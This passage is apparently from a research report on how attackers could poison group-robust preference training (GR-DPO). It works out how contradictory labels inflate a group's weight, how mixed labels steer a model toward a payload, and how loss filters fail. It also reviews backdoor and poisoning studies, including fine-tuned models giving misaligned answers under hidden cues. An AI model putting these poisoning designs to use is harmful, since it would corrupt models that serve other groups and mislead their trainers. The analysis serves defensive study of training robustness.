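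Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and flagged labels that the model strongly contradicted. Depending on the share of flipped labels, 17% to 42% of the flags were correct after one epoch and 24% to 50% after two. If the model had been memorizing the flipped labels, they should have become harder to find. But the method also gives suspicious labels less weight, which would discourage memorization, so a model trained with ordinary DPO might memorize them faster.

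Results from outside preference training show that language models can memorize contradictions almost perfectly if they train long enough. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers first learned to give the right answer even to the mislabeled problems, then memorized nearly all of the wrong answers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order for small networks that process the whole dataset at each step, with accuracy on the wrong labels rising first. Preference training normally uses small batches, so the first result is probably the better guide, but neither study involved preference pairs.

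A trainer could avoid the effects of memorization by setting the weights from held-out loss, but this would help an attacker who uses contradictory labels, because held-out loss on those labels never falls. Held-out DPO loss is also a poor guide to how well a model serves people. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows training runs in which a judge preferred the model's answers more often even though held-out loss was higher.

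Exact duplicates also cause a problem with held-out data. Ramesh and colleagues used 80% of their survey data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If a trainer split an attacker's data like this at random, about 80% of the labels in the validation set would have their opposite in the training set. The model could then fit the training copy, because the label that contradicts it would be in the validation set. A margin of 1 on the training copy would give the validation copy a loss of 1.31, almost twice the floor. Keeping all copies of a pair in the same part of the data would prevent this, provided the trainer could also recognize copies that the attacker had reworded.

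## What the attacker gains from the extra weight

Extra weight increases the influence of a group's labels on the model without changing the preferences those labels express. Self-contradictory labels can therefore reduce the other groups' influence without steering the model toward a particular behavior. Payload labels do steer the model, but the group's loss falls as the model learns them.

The sizes of these effects are derived, mostly from the five-group toy model above, which holds the honest groups' losses fixed. No one has measured them in preference training, and the few relevant measurements come from other kinds of training.

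### Weight without direction

In GR-DPO, a pair's label sets the direction in which the model moves, and the group weight multiplies the size of the move. If the model favors response A over response B, a label for B moves it more than a label for A does, so a group that submits one of each moves the model back toward B. When the margin between A and B is zero, the two labels cancel. Doubling the group's weight doubles the effect of both labels, so the margin reaches zero sooner but still stops there.

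*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* contains a related result for models in which training changes only the last layer. Flipping one label shifts the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the training step, by a fixed vector that depends on beta and the two responses but not on the model's current preferences. A group weight can lengthen this vector but can't change its direction. To steer the model, an attacker needs more labels that point in one direction than in the opposite direction, which a group that labels every pair both ways doesn't have.

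The two labels cancel only on average, because GR-DPO draws one pair at a time. If the group is small and has a high weight, each draw from it moves the model a long way, and a later draw moves it back. This jitter could damage the model, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to do harm, but it wouldn't help one who wants the model to promote a brand.

### How training on the other groups stalls

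Suppose that no other group uses the attacker's prompts, so the model can treat those prompts separately. A purely self-contradictory group has a loss of at least 0.69 under any policy, so the worst-group loss can't go below 0.69 either. A policy that brings all four honest groups down to 0.40 and stays neutral on the attacker's pairs has a worst-group loss of 0.69. The reference policy, which has learned nothing from anyone's preferences, has the same worst-group loss, as does a policy that serves three honest groups well and ignores the fourth, so all three are equally good by the worst-group objective.

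This kind of tie is a known weakness of worst-group objectives. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that with more than two groups, many models can share the lowest possible worst-group error and still differ greatly in their errors on the other groups. They propose breaking the tie by minimizing the second-highest group error, then the third-highest, and so on, which GR-DPO does not do.

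In practice, the honest groups would still learn something, because they start with most of the weight. In the toy model, a purely self-contradictory group has a loss 0.29 higher than the others. Each honest group's weight shrinks so quickly that its total training, however long the run, never exceeds what it would get from about 690 updates at a constant weight of 0.2. Almost nine tenths of that training comes in the first 1,000 updates. In the second 1,000, each honest group gets 8% of the training it would get with equal weights.

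A loss gap of 0.13 is more realistic for noisy human labels, and it raises the limit to about 1,550 updates' worth. The damage therefore depends on how quickly the honest groups learn. If they need only a few hundred updates, the attacker gains weight too late to do much harm.

The choice of optimizer also matters. In their survey test, Ramesh and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. The attacker's contradictory labels would keep that size high, because each one still produces a half-strength pull at a margin of zero. The honest groups' updates would therefore probably stay small wherever they depend on the same parameters. If the attacker's pairs produced no gradient at all, AdamW would scale the honest groups' small gradients back up and largely undo the stall.

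The harm is more direct when the attacker's pairs share prompts with honest ones and the model can't tell the groups apart. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example of the same problem. A model must use one number to predict the values in two groups, and it can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. Every value in one group is 0.1, while the other group's values are fair coin flips, scored 0 or 1. The squared errors are:

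| Prediction | Error on the constant group | Error on the coin flips | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The worst-group objective selects 0.6, which lowers the error on the coin flips by 0.03 and raises the error on the constant group by 0.21. Most of the coin-flip error is irreducible. In preference training, the best policy for a group whose preferences contradict each other is to be indifferent between the responses, so the model would lose what the honest groups had taught it on the shared prompts.

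Something like the stall has happened in training with no attacker. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model to imitate three larger ones that specialized in mathematics, code and instruction following. They used group DRO to divide the training among the three subjects. When the loss was the raw difference between the small model and each teacher, code eventually got the entire training budget. Instruction following got almost nothing, although it had fallen furthest from its own best level.

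Another run used each subject's loss divided by its starting value. A brief spike in the loss on code raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst subject. One large enough spike might therefore give an attacker a lasting gain in weight, even if the loss doesn't stay high.

### Mixing contradictory and payload labels

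An attacker who wants both to hold weight and to steer has to divide the group's labels between the two purposes. Let c be the share of the group's pairs that are evenly contradictory, and suppose the rest are payload labels that the model can learn perfectly. The contradictory pairs have a minimum loss of 0.69 and the payload pairs have a minimum of zero, so

loss floor of the group = c × 0.69

Adding more contradictory labels raises the group's loss floor, so the group gets more weight, but it leaves the attacker fewer labels to steer the model with. The following table shows this trade-off for a group of 50 pairs, assuming that the model has already learned the payload and that the four honest groups have a loss of 0.40. The step size is 0.01, as before.

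| Contradictory pairs | Payload pairs | Loss floor | Group weight after 1,000 updates | Payload's share of the whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0 |

With 20 contradictory pairs (c = 0.4), the group's loss floor is below the honest groups' loss, so it loses weight. With 40 (c = 0.8), it gains weight, but only ten pairs are left to carry the payload. The group gains weight in the long run only if c is above 0.58. If noisier labels raise the honest groups' loss to 0.56, c has to be above 0.81.

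The weight in the top row falls that low only because the model has learned the payload, so it doesn't mean the attack failed. Until then, the payload labels have a high loss of their own, especially if they go against what the model already prefers. If the attacker only wants the behavior to appear on the group's own prompts, contradictory labels may be unnecessary.

Keeping contradictory and payload labels on separate pairs is also inefficient. If all the labels concern the same behavior, the mixture of 40 contradictory and 10 payload pairs contains 30 labels for the payload and 20 against it. An attacker could instead split the labels 60–40 on every pair, which keeps the same surplus but raises the floor from 0.55 to 0.67 and the weight after 1,000 updates from 0.54 to 0.79. The other mixture, with 20 contradictory and 30 payload pairs, becomes an 80–20 split, which raises the floor from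 0.28 to 0.50 and the weight from 0.07 to 0.41.

The surplus labels then account for 16% of the whole objective with the 60–40 split and 24% with the 80–20 split, compared with 11% and 4% for the separate mixtures. But the model can at best match the split, so a 60–40 split teaches it a preference of only 60%.

Even that may be enough to change what the model writes. A preference of 60% corresponds to a margin of 0.41, and the margin is beta times the change in the log odds between the two responses. The odds in favor of the payload response would rise by a factor of 2.2 with a beta of 0.5, and by a factor of nearly 60 with a beta of 0.1, a common setting for DPO.

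### Leverage per pair

One measure of the attacker's advantage is a pair's share of the training objective divided by its share in ordinary DPO, where all pairs count equally. This ratio, called leverage, equals its group's weight times N / N_g, where N is the size of the dataset and N_g is the size of the group.

*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes et al., 2024) studies people who coordinate their data to influence a model. It uses a closely related quantity, the effective size of the collective, which is the collective's share of the training data after reweighting. A group with 50 of 10,000 pairs has an actual size of 0.5%, but in the toy model its effective size is its group weight.

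| Weighting | Group weight | Leverage over ordinary DPO | Weight of an attacker's pair relative to an honest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal fixed group weights | 0.20 | 40 | about 50 |
| Adaptive, loss gap of 0.13, after 1,000 updates | 0.48 | 96 | about 180 |
| Adaptive, upper limit | 1 | 200 | no limit |

If the trainer balanced the groups and never adjusted the weights, the attacker would still have the 40-fold advantage and would not need contradictory labels. Adaptive weights multiply that advantage by 2.4 after 1,000 updates, and can never multiply it by more than the number of groups. The values in the last column have no upper limit because the honest groups' weights can shrink toward zero.

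The balance between the two effects depends on the dataset. With 20 groups instead of five, the same 50 pairs would have a leverage of 10 under equal weights and 32 after 1,000 updates with the same loss gap. The limit would still be 200, so adaptivity could multiply the equal-weight leverage by up to 20. In the survey data that Ramesh and colleagues used, the smallest country made up about 12% of the total. A pair from that country would have a leverage of 1.6 under equal weights and 8.2 at most, so adaptivity would account for most of the possible gain, but the gain would be small.

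Leverage overstates how far an attacker can steer the model, because it applies to every pair in the group, including those that cancel out. Under equal fixed weights, a group of 50 payload labels devotes 20% of the objective to the payload. With adaptive weights, the 80–20 split reaches 24% after 1,000 updates. But if the honest groups have a loss of 0.56, the 80–20 split reaches only 7% and the 60–40 split 9%. Against noisy human labels, contradictions would therefore need much longer than 1,000 updates to give the payload the share that equal fixed weights provide from the start. They are much better suited to taking weight away from the other groups.

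Ben-Dov and colleagues used synthetic data and image classifiers to measure how reweighting affects the success of coordinated collectives. Small collectives had more success under methods designed to protect poorly served groups than under ordinary training, while large ones had less. This is consistent with the toy model, where an attacker with a tenth of the data would have a leverage of only 2 under equal weights and one with half the data would lose influence.

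### When the payload spreads beyond the group

A payload that affects only prompts with the attacker's group name would do little harm to anyone else. Whether it spreads further depends on what the prompts contain and on what the model learns from the other groups' labels.

If the prompts don't include group names, the payload competes directly with honest labels on the same topic. Suppose 1% of each honest group's pairs concern the topic, about 100 pairs in total, all labeled against the payload. In ordinary DPO, these honest pairs outnumber the attacker's 50 by two to one, and the best policy prefers the payload response 33% of the time. Under equal fixed group weights, the honest pairs on this topic have a combined weight of 0.008 and the attacker's have 0.2, so the best policy prefers the payload response 96% of the time. Each honest group's average loss rises by only about 0.03, because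 the other 99% of its pairs are unaffected.

Adaptive weights would partly correct this. A group of 50 payload labels would lose weight once its loss fell below the honest groups' 0.40. Its weight would settle at about 0.02, with the model preferring the payload response 67% of the time. Contradictory labels on separate prompts weaken the correction. With 20 contradictory and 30 payload pairs, the group's loss doesn't fall to 0.40 until the model prefers the payload response 81% of the time. With 40 contradictory pairs, the loss never falls that low, so the group keeps gaining weight and the preference approaches 100%. Contradictions help most with steering here because they stop the rule from cutting the group's weight.

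A common topic is much harder to take over. If all of an honest group's pairs concerned the topic, that group's loss would exceed 0.69 as soon as the model favored the payload response, and the weight would move back to the group. At the exact solution, the attacker could at most make the model indifferent between the two responses.

Ben-Dov and colleagues build on an earlier bound, also for classifiers, in which a collective can plant a signal more easily if the signal is rare in everyone else's data. The bound multiplies the signal's frequency in that other data by (1 - size) / size, where size is the collective's share of the data. If reweighting raises the collective's effective share from 0.5% to 20%, this factor falls from 199 to 4. Ignoring a correction term for reweighting, the signal could then be about 50 times as common in everyone else's data for the same guarantee.

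Group names in the prompts help contain the payload only if something teaches the model that the payload applies to one group. Suppose the model's margin on a prompt is the sum of a part shared by all prompts and a part specific to the group name. If the two parts respond equally to training, a payload that reaches a margin of 2.2 on the attacker's prompts adds 1.1 to each part. The shared 1.1 also applies to prompts with another group's name or no name, so the model prefers the payload response on those prompts 75% of the time. If the name has half as much influence as the rest of the prompt, the shared part takes 80% of the margin and the 75% rises to 85%.

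Honest labels on the same topic would correct the shared part. If they pushed it to -2.2, the part tied to the attacker's group would have to reach 4.4, and the payload would affect only that group's prompts. But an attacker who has taken most of the weight slows this correction, and if no one else's data covers the topic, the correction doesn't happen.

A model can share parameters between groups even when its input identifies the group. In the main synthetic test by Ramesh and colleagues, the model received different features for each group but used the same four parameters for both, so a label from one group could change the policy for the other.

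In a large language model, the boundary probably wouldn't follow the group name exactly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. On general questions, the model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave such answers to three of them 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. None of the reworded questions had to be about recipes.

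They found a larger effect when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, 22.3% of the model's answers were misaligned if a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, compared with less than 0.4% without that prompt. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the rates may not carry over to DPO. But the results suggest that a payload the model learns to produce when a prompt names a country could also appear when a prompt mentions that country's cities or food, and that a test without such cues could miss it.

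Experiments on inoculation prompting offer some evidence that names can be used to contain a behavior. This technique adds a prompt during training that calls for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows less of the trait when the prompt is absent. In one test in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model had already learned to associate the name Bob with speaking Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt. The same approach was less effective with Alice, a name the model had learned to associate with capital letters. Inoculated traits could also return under other prompts. For example, a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code still gave misaligned answers when told "You write secure code". An unfamiliar group label, such as a customer number, might contain a payload even less well, because the model would have no prior associations with it.

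## Evidence from robust optimization: high-loss data and poisoned data look alike

The closest measurements of how reweighting affects poisoned data come mostly from classifiers, where every example has a correct label. In these studies, a few poisoned examples were hard for a model to learn, just as examples from a small minority are. A method that gives hard examples more weight to help minorities can therefore give poisoned examples more weight too. The attackers relied on this difficulty and didn't use contradictory labels to keep a group's loss high.

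### Poisoned images that pass for a minority

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two standard image datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and waterbirds. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up about 1% of the images. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, which the model must classify as blond or not blond. Its smallest group, blond men, is also about 1%.

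The two methods they attacked have to infer which images belong to a minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, flags every training image that model misclassifies, and then trains a second model on data with many copies of each flagged image. GEORGE also trains a first model, but it clusters the images using that model's internal representations and runs group DRO on the clusters.

Most of the tests used a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds images that have a white square in one corner and a wrong label. The model learns to give that label whenever it sees the square. Another attack tries to lower accuracy on a chosen group by flipping labels, and a third makes small changes to images but leaves their labels correct. Poisoned images made up 2% of the data in the label-flipping attack and 1% in the others. For comparison, the researchers repeated each test after removing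 the poisoned images by hand from the set to be amplified, while leaving them in the training data.

| Method and dataset | Attack | Poisoned images amplified | Smallest real group amplified | Attack success, normal run | Attack success, poison not amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
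| JTT, Waterbirds | Flipped labels | 98.2% | 94.6% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Altered images | 100% | 96.2% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Both methods amplified a slightly larger share of the poison than of the minority they were meant to help. They amplified at most 12.5% of the images from the large groups. The backdoor succeeds when the model classifies a test image correctly without the square and wrongly with it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 79% whether or not JTT amplified the poison, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the backdoor. The altered-image result is weak evidence, because that attack had five target images and three runs, so the gap between 13.3% and 20.0% is one image out of 15.

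The gap between 97.7% and 0.3% overstates how much worse JTT is than ordinary training. JTT used 50 copies of each flagged CelebA image, and it flagged nearly a tenth of the large groups as well. By a rough count, the poison made up 7.5% of the second model's training data in the normal run and 0.16% in the comparison run. In ordinary training it would have made up 1%, so the backdoor might have had some success.

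Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compare JTT with ordinary training for the label-flipping attack on CelebA. They measure the attack's success by the relative drop in accuracy on the targeted group. With 1% poison, the drop was 14.1% under JTT and 0.1% under ordinary training. With 2%, it was 46.8% and 0.3%. The 2% attack also removed most of JTT's benefit. Worst-group accuracy under JTT was 83.3% with 0.5% poison and 48.2% with 2%, compared with 45.6% under ordinary training.

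When JTT made 20 copies of each flagged Waterbirds image instead of 100, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20.4% to 66.6%. Part of the explanation may be that the poison's share of the training data falls only from about 11% to 8%, by the same rough count, because JTT also makes fewer copies of everything else it flags. The backdoor also succeeded more often on a larger image model, at 70.6%.

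Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran one test on text. They used AFR, a method that retrains a model's last layer with more weight on examples the model predicts poorly. With 1% poison, the label-flipping attack's success was 14.4% under AFR and 5.3% under ordinary training. The dataset is MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, according to the paper's text, but CelebA according to the results table's caption.

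GEORGE is the closest of these methods to GR-DPO, because it uses group DRO. It put most of the poison in the same small cluster as the real waterbirds on land, so the two gained weight together. An attacker who can declare a group has an easier task, because the poisoned examples don't have to resemble a minority. The group label alone determines which weight they get.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

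Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result about using loss to distinguish poisoned examples from minority-group examples. The result covers a binary classifier and an attacker who flips the labels of examples from the group that is easiest for the model to classify.

Because the probabilities of the two classes sum to 1, a model that gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 in its easiest group gives the flipped labels an average of 0.05. The poison looks worse than any real group as long as every real group has an average above 0.05 for its own correct labels. The paper's proof assumes an equivalent condition, on the grounds that an attacker can add only a few examples. The condition would fail if the model were even more confidently wrong about a real minority than about the flipped examples.

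This seems to hold on CelebA. Without poison, the average loss was 0.07 in the easiest group and 1.90 for blond men. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.15 for the correct label, so a flipped label in the easiest group would get a probability of about 0.07. Backdoor images made from the easiest group succeeded 97.7% of the time, but those made from blond men succeeded only 0.1% of the time. The model already tends to call blond men "not blond", so a label that agrees with this mistake is easy to learn and gets no extra weight. An attacker doesn't need to know the groups, though, because poison drawn at random from a whole class still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

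The theorem itself is about individual examples. It assumes that the probabilities for poisoned and real examples are independent and have the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is at most

0.5 × (gap between the two average probabilities) × sqrt(1 / sqrt(1 - e) - 1)

then a poisoned example has a higher loss than a real one with a probability above 1 - e. For a probability of 90%, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.12 times the gap. The gap between blond men and the poison on CelebA is about 0.08, so the limit would be about 0.01, and individual photographs surely vary more than that. The measured amplification is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. JTT doesn't need the poison to have the highest loss, because it flags everything that the first model gets wrong.

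The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests, because it applies only to methods that amplify every example above some level of loss. If poisoned examples had higher losses than every real group, a trainer could separate them from those groups by ignoring the highest losses.

### Removing the poison also removes minorities

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested the opposite approach with EPIc, a defense that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. EPIc removed nearly all of the poison and stopped the backdoor almost completely, but it also removed most examples from the smallest real group, a rate similar to that for the poison.

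On a 10% sample of CelebA, normal EPIc had a worst-group accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 54.8% for a version forced to keep every minority image. Average accuracy was about 94% for both versions, so it did not reflect this gap. On Waterbirds, normal EPIc's worst-group accuracy was 3 to 7 percentage points lower than the forced version's, depending on the attack.

The performance drop on CelebA shrank with more data, to 9 points on a 20% sample, 4 on a 50% sample and 2 on the full dataset, where it was well within the variation between runs. The larger drop on the 10% sample may be more relevant, because that sample contained only about 150 blond men, which is closer to the size of a small declared group in a preference dataset.

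Using EPIc to choose which images JTT should not amplify didn't solve the problem either. Getting the backdoor's success rate below 1% on Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. A perfect filter would have kept that accuracy above 80%.

The researchers found a similar drawback in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data. Taking the median of the clients' updates, a common protection against malicious updates, barely changed average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points.

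### Poisoning models that must treat groups equally

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) attacked simple classifiers trained under equalized odds, a fairness constraint that requires similar error rates in two groups for each true label. The attacker could choose which recorded group to target. One of the training methods they attacked is a game, similar to group DRO, in which one player lowers the loss and the other raises the penalty for breaking the constraint.

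The main dataset was COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended, with race as the group. The attacker added poisoned records equal to 10% of the clean data. In the weaker attack, the attacker could only choose which real records to add, with their true labels, while the stronger attack also allowed flipping labels. The table gives test accuracy under the most damaging attack of each kind.

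| Training | No attack | Chosen real records | Chosen records and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Error gap of at most 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| Error gap of at most 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| Equal error rates | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

An attacker who added real records to the training data lowered accuracy by 6 points when the model had no constraint and by 20 points when its error gap was limited to 0.01. The most effective attacks on the constrained models mainly added records from the smaller racial group with that group's rarer label. The clean data contained only about 150 such records (7.2%), fewer than the roughly 210 the attacker added. The constraint gives this small set as much importance as the larger ones. When the model can't lower its error rate on the small set, it can still satisfy the constraint by making more mistakes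 elsewhere, and the majority group lost the most accuracy. The unconstrained model got nearly all of the poisoned records wrong, and they affected it much less.

The attack also defeated the purpose of the constraint. On test data, the model with a permitted error gap of 0.01 had an actual gap of 0.37 under the weaker attack, compared with 0.21 for an unconstrained model with no attack.

The size of these effects depends partly on how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. Because accuracy on the full COMPAS dataset was 67%, they kept only the 60% of records that were easiest to classify and let the attacker choose from the hard records they had excluded. This made the clean data unusually easy to classify and the available poison unusually hard. On a second dataset, for predicting income, poisoning with real records alone did little damage. When the attacker also flipped labels, accuracy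 fell from 93.8% to 80.9% with a permitted gap of 0.01, and from 94.3% to 89.3% without a constraint.

### Discarding the highest losses

If high-loss examples are the problem, a trainer could discard those with the highest loss before reweighting the rest. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2021) does this for versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that don't use group labels. One of these, CVaR, trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss.

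They first showed that outliers were harming DRO in ordinary datasets. On COMPAS, DRO was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group. After they removed the fifth or so of training records with the highest losses, DRO became stable and accurate. They then randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which made ordinary training only slightly worse but DRO much worse.

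DORO drops the small share of each training batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of about 269,000 online comments that BERT, a small language model, had to classify as toxic or not.

| Training | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 68.0% |

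Dropping 0.5% of each batch worked best on CelebA, and dropping more eventually lowered worst-group accuracy. The gain on CivilComments is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. The outliers in these tests were already in the data, and no attacker had designed them to avoid the filter.

The theory offers little protection to very small groups. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of two quantities. The first is three times the value that DORO minimizes. The second is

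3 × (s / a) × sqrt(d / (1 - d))

where a is the smallest group's share of the data, d is the share that DORO discards, and s is a bound on the typical size of the loss (formally, its root mean square). If a and d are both 0.5%, this comes to more than 42 times s. In DPO, s is at least 0.69, the loss that every group has before training, so the limit would be about 29, which is far too high to guarantee anything.

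Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, criticize DORO on other grounds. DORO's guarantees apply to the optimal solution of its objective, but nobody has proved that the batch-by-batch algorithm gets close to that solution. They also rest on unusual assumptions, so they don't reduce to the standard robust statistics results when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

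Filtering by loss can fail even when the task is only to estimate an average. Suppose that each data point has 10,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the loss is the squared distance from the estimate. Clean points then lie about 100 units from their true average. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can put all the poisoned points 100 units from that average in the same direction. None of them has an unusual loss, so the filter doesn't single them out, but together they move the average by one unit. Gradients in model training are also averages of vectors with many coordinates, so the same attack could work there.

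### What a guarantee against contamination covers

Li and colleagues use a different filter, which searches for directions in which the data have unusually high variance. In the example above, the poison raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to about 100. The filter finds that direction, gives less weight to the points farthest out along it, and repeats. The remaining error grows with the square root of the poisoned share and doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. With 1% poison, it would be on the order of 0.1, not 1.

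Li and colleagues build this filter into Wasserstein DRO, which prepares a model for test data in which examples have moved a limited average distance from the originals. The attacker may inspect the clean data and replace any share of it, up to half, with anything. They prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time and that its worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount proportional to the square root of that share. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) gave an earlier method for such problems, but its error bound generally grows with the number of coordinates. Li and colleagues show that one version of that method's objective is infinite for every possible answer when the task is to estimate an average.

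They show that for convex losses that depend on a weighted sum of the input features and don't rise too steeply, Wasserstein DRO is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters. This method doesn't give any example or group more weight for having a high loss, so an attacker has no reweighting to exploit, but it doesn't protect declared groups either.

### What carries over to preference pairs

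The most relevant recent test on preference data can't show whether group reweighting amplifies the effect of poisoned data, because Jian and Yang switched off TPO's group reweighting when they flipped 10% to 40% of the preference labels in their training data. They tuned only the part that guards against unreliable labels.

Some of the theory carries over to preference training. A preference pair has two possible labels whose probabilities sum to 1, as in the theorem, so reversing the labels that a model predicts most confidently produces the highest losses. A group can also keep its loss high by submitting both labels for every pair. The model then assigns those labels an average probability of exactly 0.5, whatever it has learned, so it appears to fit that group worse than any group whose preferences it predicts better than chance.

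The gap would usually be small. With the margins Jiang and colleagues measured on human preferences, the average probability for honest labels would be roughly 0.6. Individual pairs vary far too much for the theorem to apply to a gap of 0.1. But GR-DPO adds up a group's losses throughout training, so individual pairs don't have to stand out.

For the same reason, a filter like DORO's would be badly suited to stopping this attack. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending the idea to group DRO but leave the design to others. Suppose a trainer discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest losses. Suppose also that one in four honest labels goes against its group's prevailing view, and that the model's predicted probabilities match that split. The dissenting labels then have a loss of 1.39 and the other honest labels have a loss of 0.29. The attacker's evenly split labels, on prompts that nobody else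 uses, each have a loss of 0.69, so the filter would discard only dissenting honest labels. The average loss of the honest groups would fall from 0.56 to 0.47, which would increase the attacker's lead from 0.13 to 0.22. In the five-group example, the attacker would then get half of the weight after about 620 updates, compared with about 1,060 without the filter.

The filter would work better against payload labels that contradict a strong preference of the model, but honest minorities produce such labels too. In the earlier example with 90 majority labels and 10 minority ones, discarding the 10% of labels with the highest losses would remove every minority label. EPIc had much the same effect on photographs of blond men, although those labels were objectively correct. With preferences, a trainer may have no fact about the example to check that would distinguish a sincere minority from an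 attacker.

The measured attack success rates carry over less well to GR-DPO. A model can learn to associate a white square with a label, so the loss on backdoor images falls during training. JTT keeps amplifying these images because it selects which examples to duplicate only once, before the second model starts training. GR-DPO would reduce the weight of a group whose loss had fallen below the others'. The experiments show that extra weight can make a small amount of poison effective, but they don't test whether contradictory labels can keep that weight.

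Guarantees like the one Li and colleagues prove might apply to DPO if training changes only the model's last layer, because the margin is then a weighted sum of features and the DPO loss has the required shape. An attacker with 50 of 10,000 pairs controls 0.5% of the data, which such a method could tolerate if it minimized the average loss. But a worst-group objective also requires an accurate loss for each group, and the same attacker controls every pair in one group. No statistical method can recover a group's honest preferences from data that contain none, so the trainer has to limit that group's weight or check who its members are.

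## Evidence from federated learning: clients that inflate their loss

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, each trains it on its own data, and the server combines their updates into a new model. Some servers give more weight to clients with high losses, so a client can increase its weight by overstating its loss. Experiments on this attack are probably the closest published analogue to an attack on group weights in preference training.

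### Two rules that favor badly served clients

Ordinary federated averaging gives each client a fixed weight, often its share of the data. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) instead minimizes the highest client loss, so it has the same objective as group DRO, with clients in place of groups.

q-fair federated learning (q-FFL) is a compromise between the two. It raises each client's loss to the power q + 1 before adding the losses up, which multiplies each client's pull on the model by its loss to the power q. When q is zero, this is ordinary averaging, and as q grows it approaches AFL.

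If the five groups in the earlier example were clients, with a loss of 0.69 for the stuck one and 0.40 for each of the others, q-FFL would give the stuck client 21% of the weight with q = 0.1, 30% with q = 1 and 79% with q = 5. Those shares would stay the same unless the losses changed, because q-FFL uses only current losses. A small, lasting gap therefore helps an attacker less than it would under GR-DPO, where its effect accumulates.

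### One client adds a constant to its loss

*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways for a client to inflate its loss. In a bias attack, the client adds a constant to its loss. The constant has zero gradient, so the client's update stays the same and the attack works only by raising the client's weight. In a scaling attack, the client multiplies its loss, which also multiplies its update and can do damage even under ordinary averaging.

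They tested the bias attack on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income. One client had the records of 413 people with PhDs, and the other had those of 32,148 people without. The PhD client was the attacker, but its data were genuine. The worst possible result was therefore a model trained only on the PhDs, which was still 81.05% accurate overall.

| Rule | Constant added | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for PhDs |
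|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 0 | 83.26% | 77.90% |
| AFL | 0.1 | 82.30% | 74.59% |
| AFL | 1 | 81.86% | 74.25% |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 0 | 83.26% | 76.80% |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 5,000 | 81.19% | 74.14% |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 10,000 | 81.07% | 73.48% |
| q-FFL, q = 0.1 | 10,000 | 83.36% | 76.80% |
| Training on PhDs only | – | 81.05% | 72.82% |

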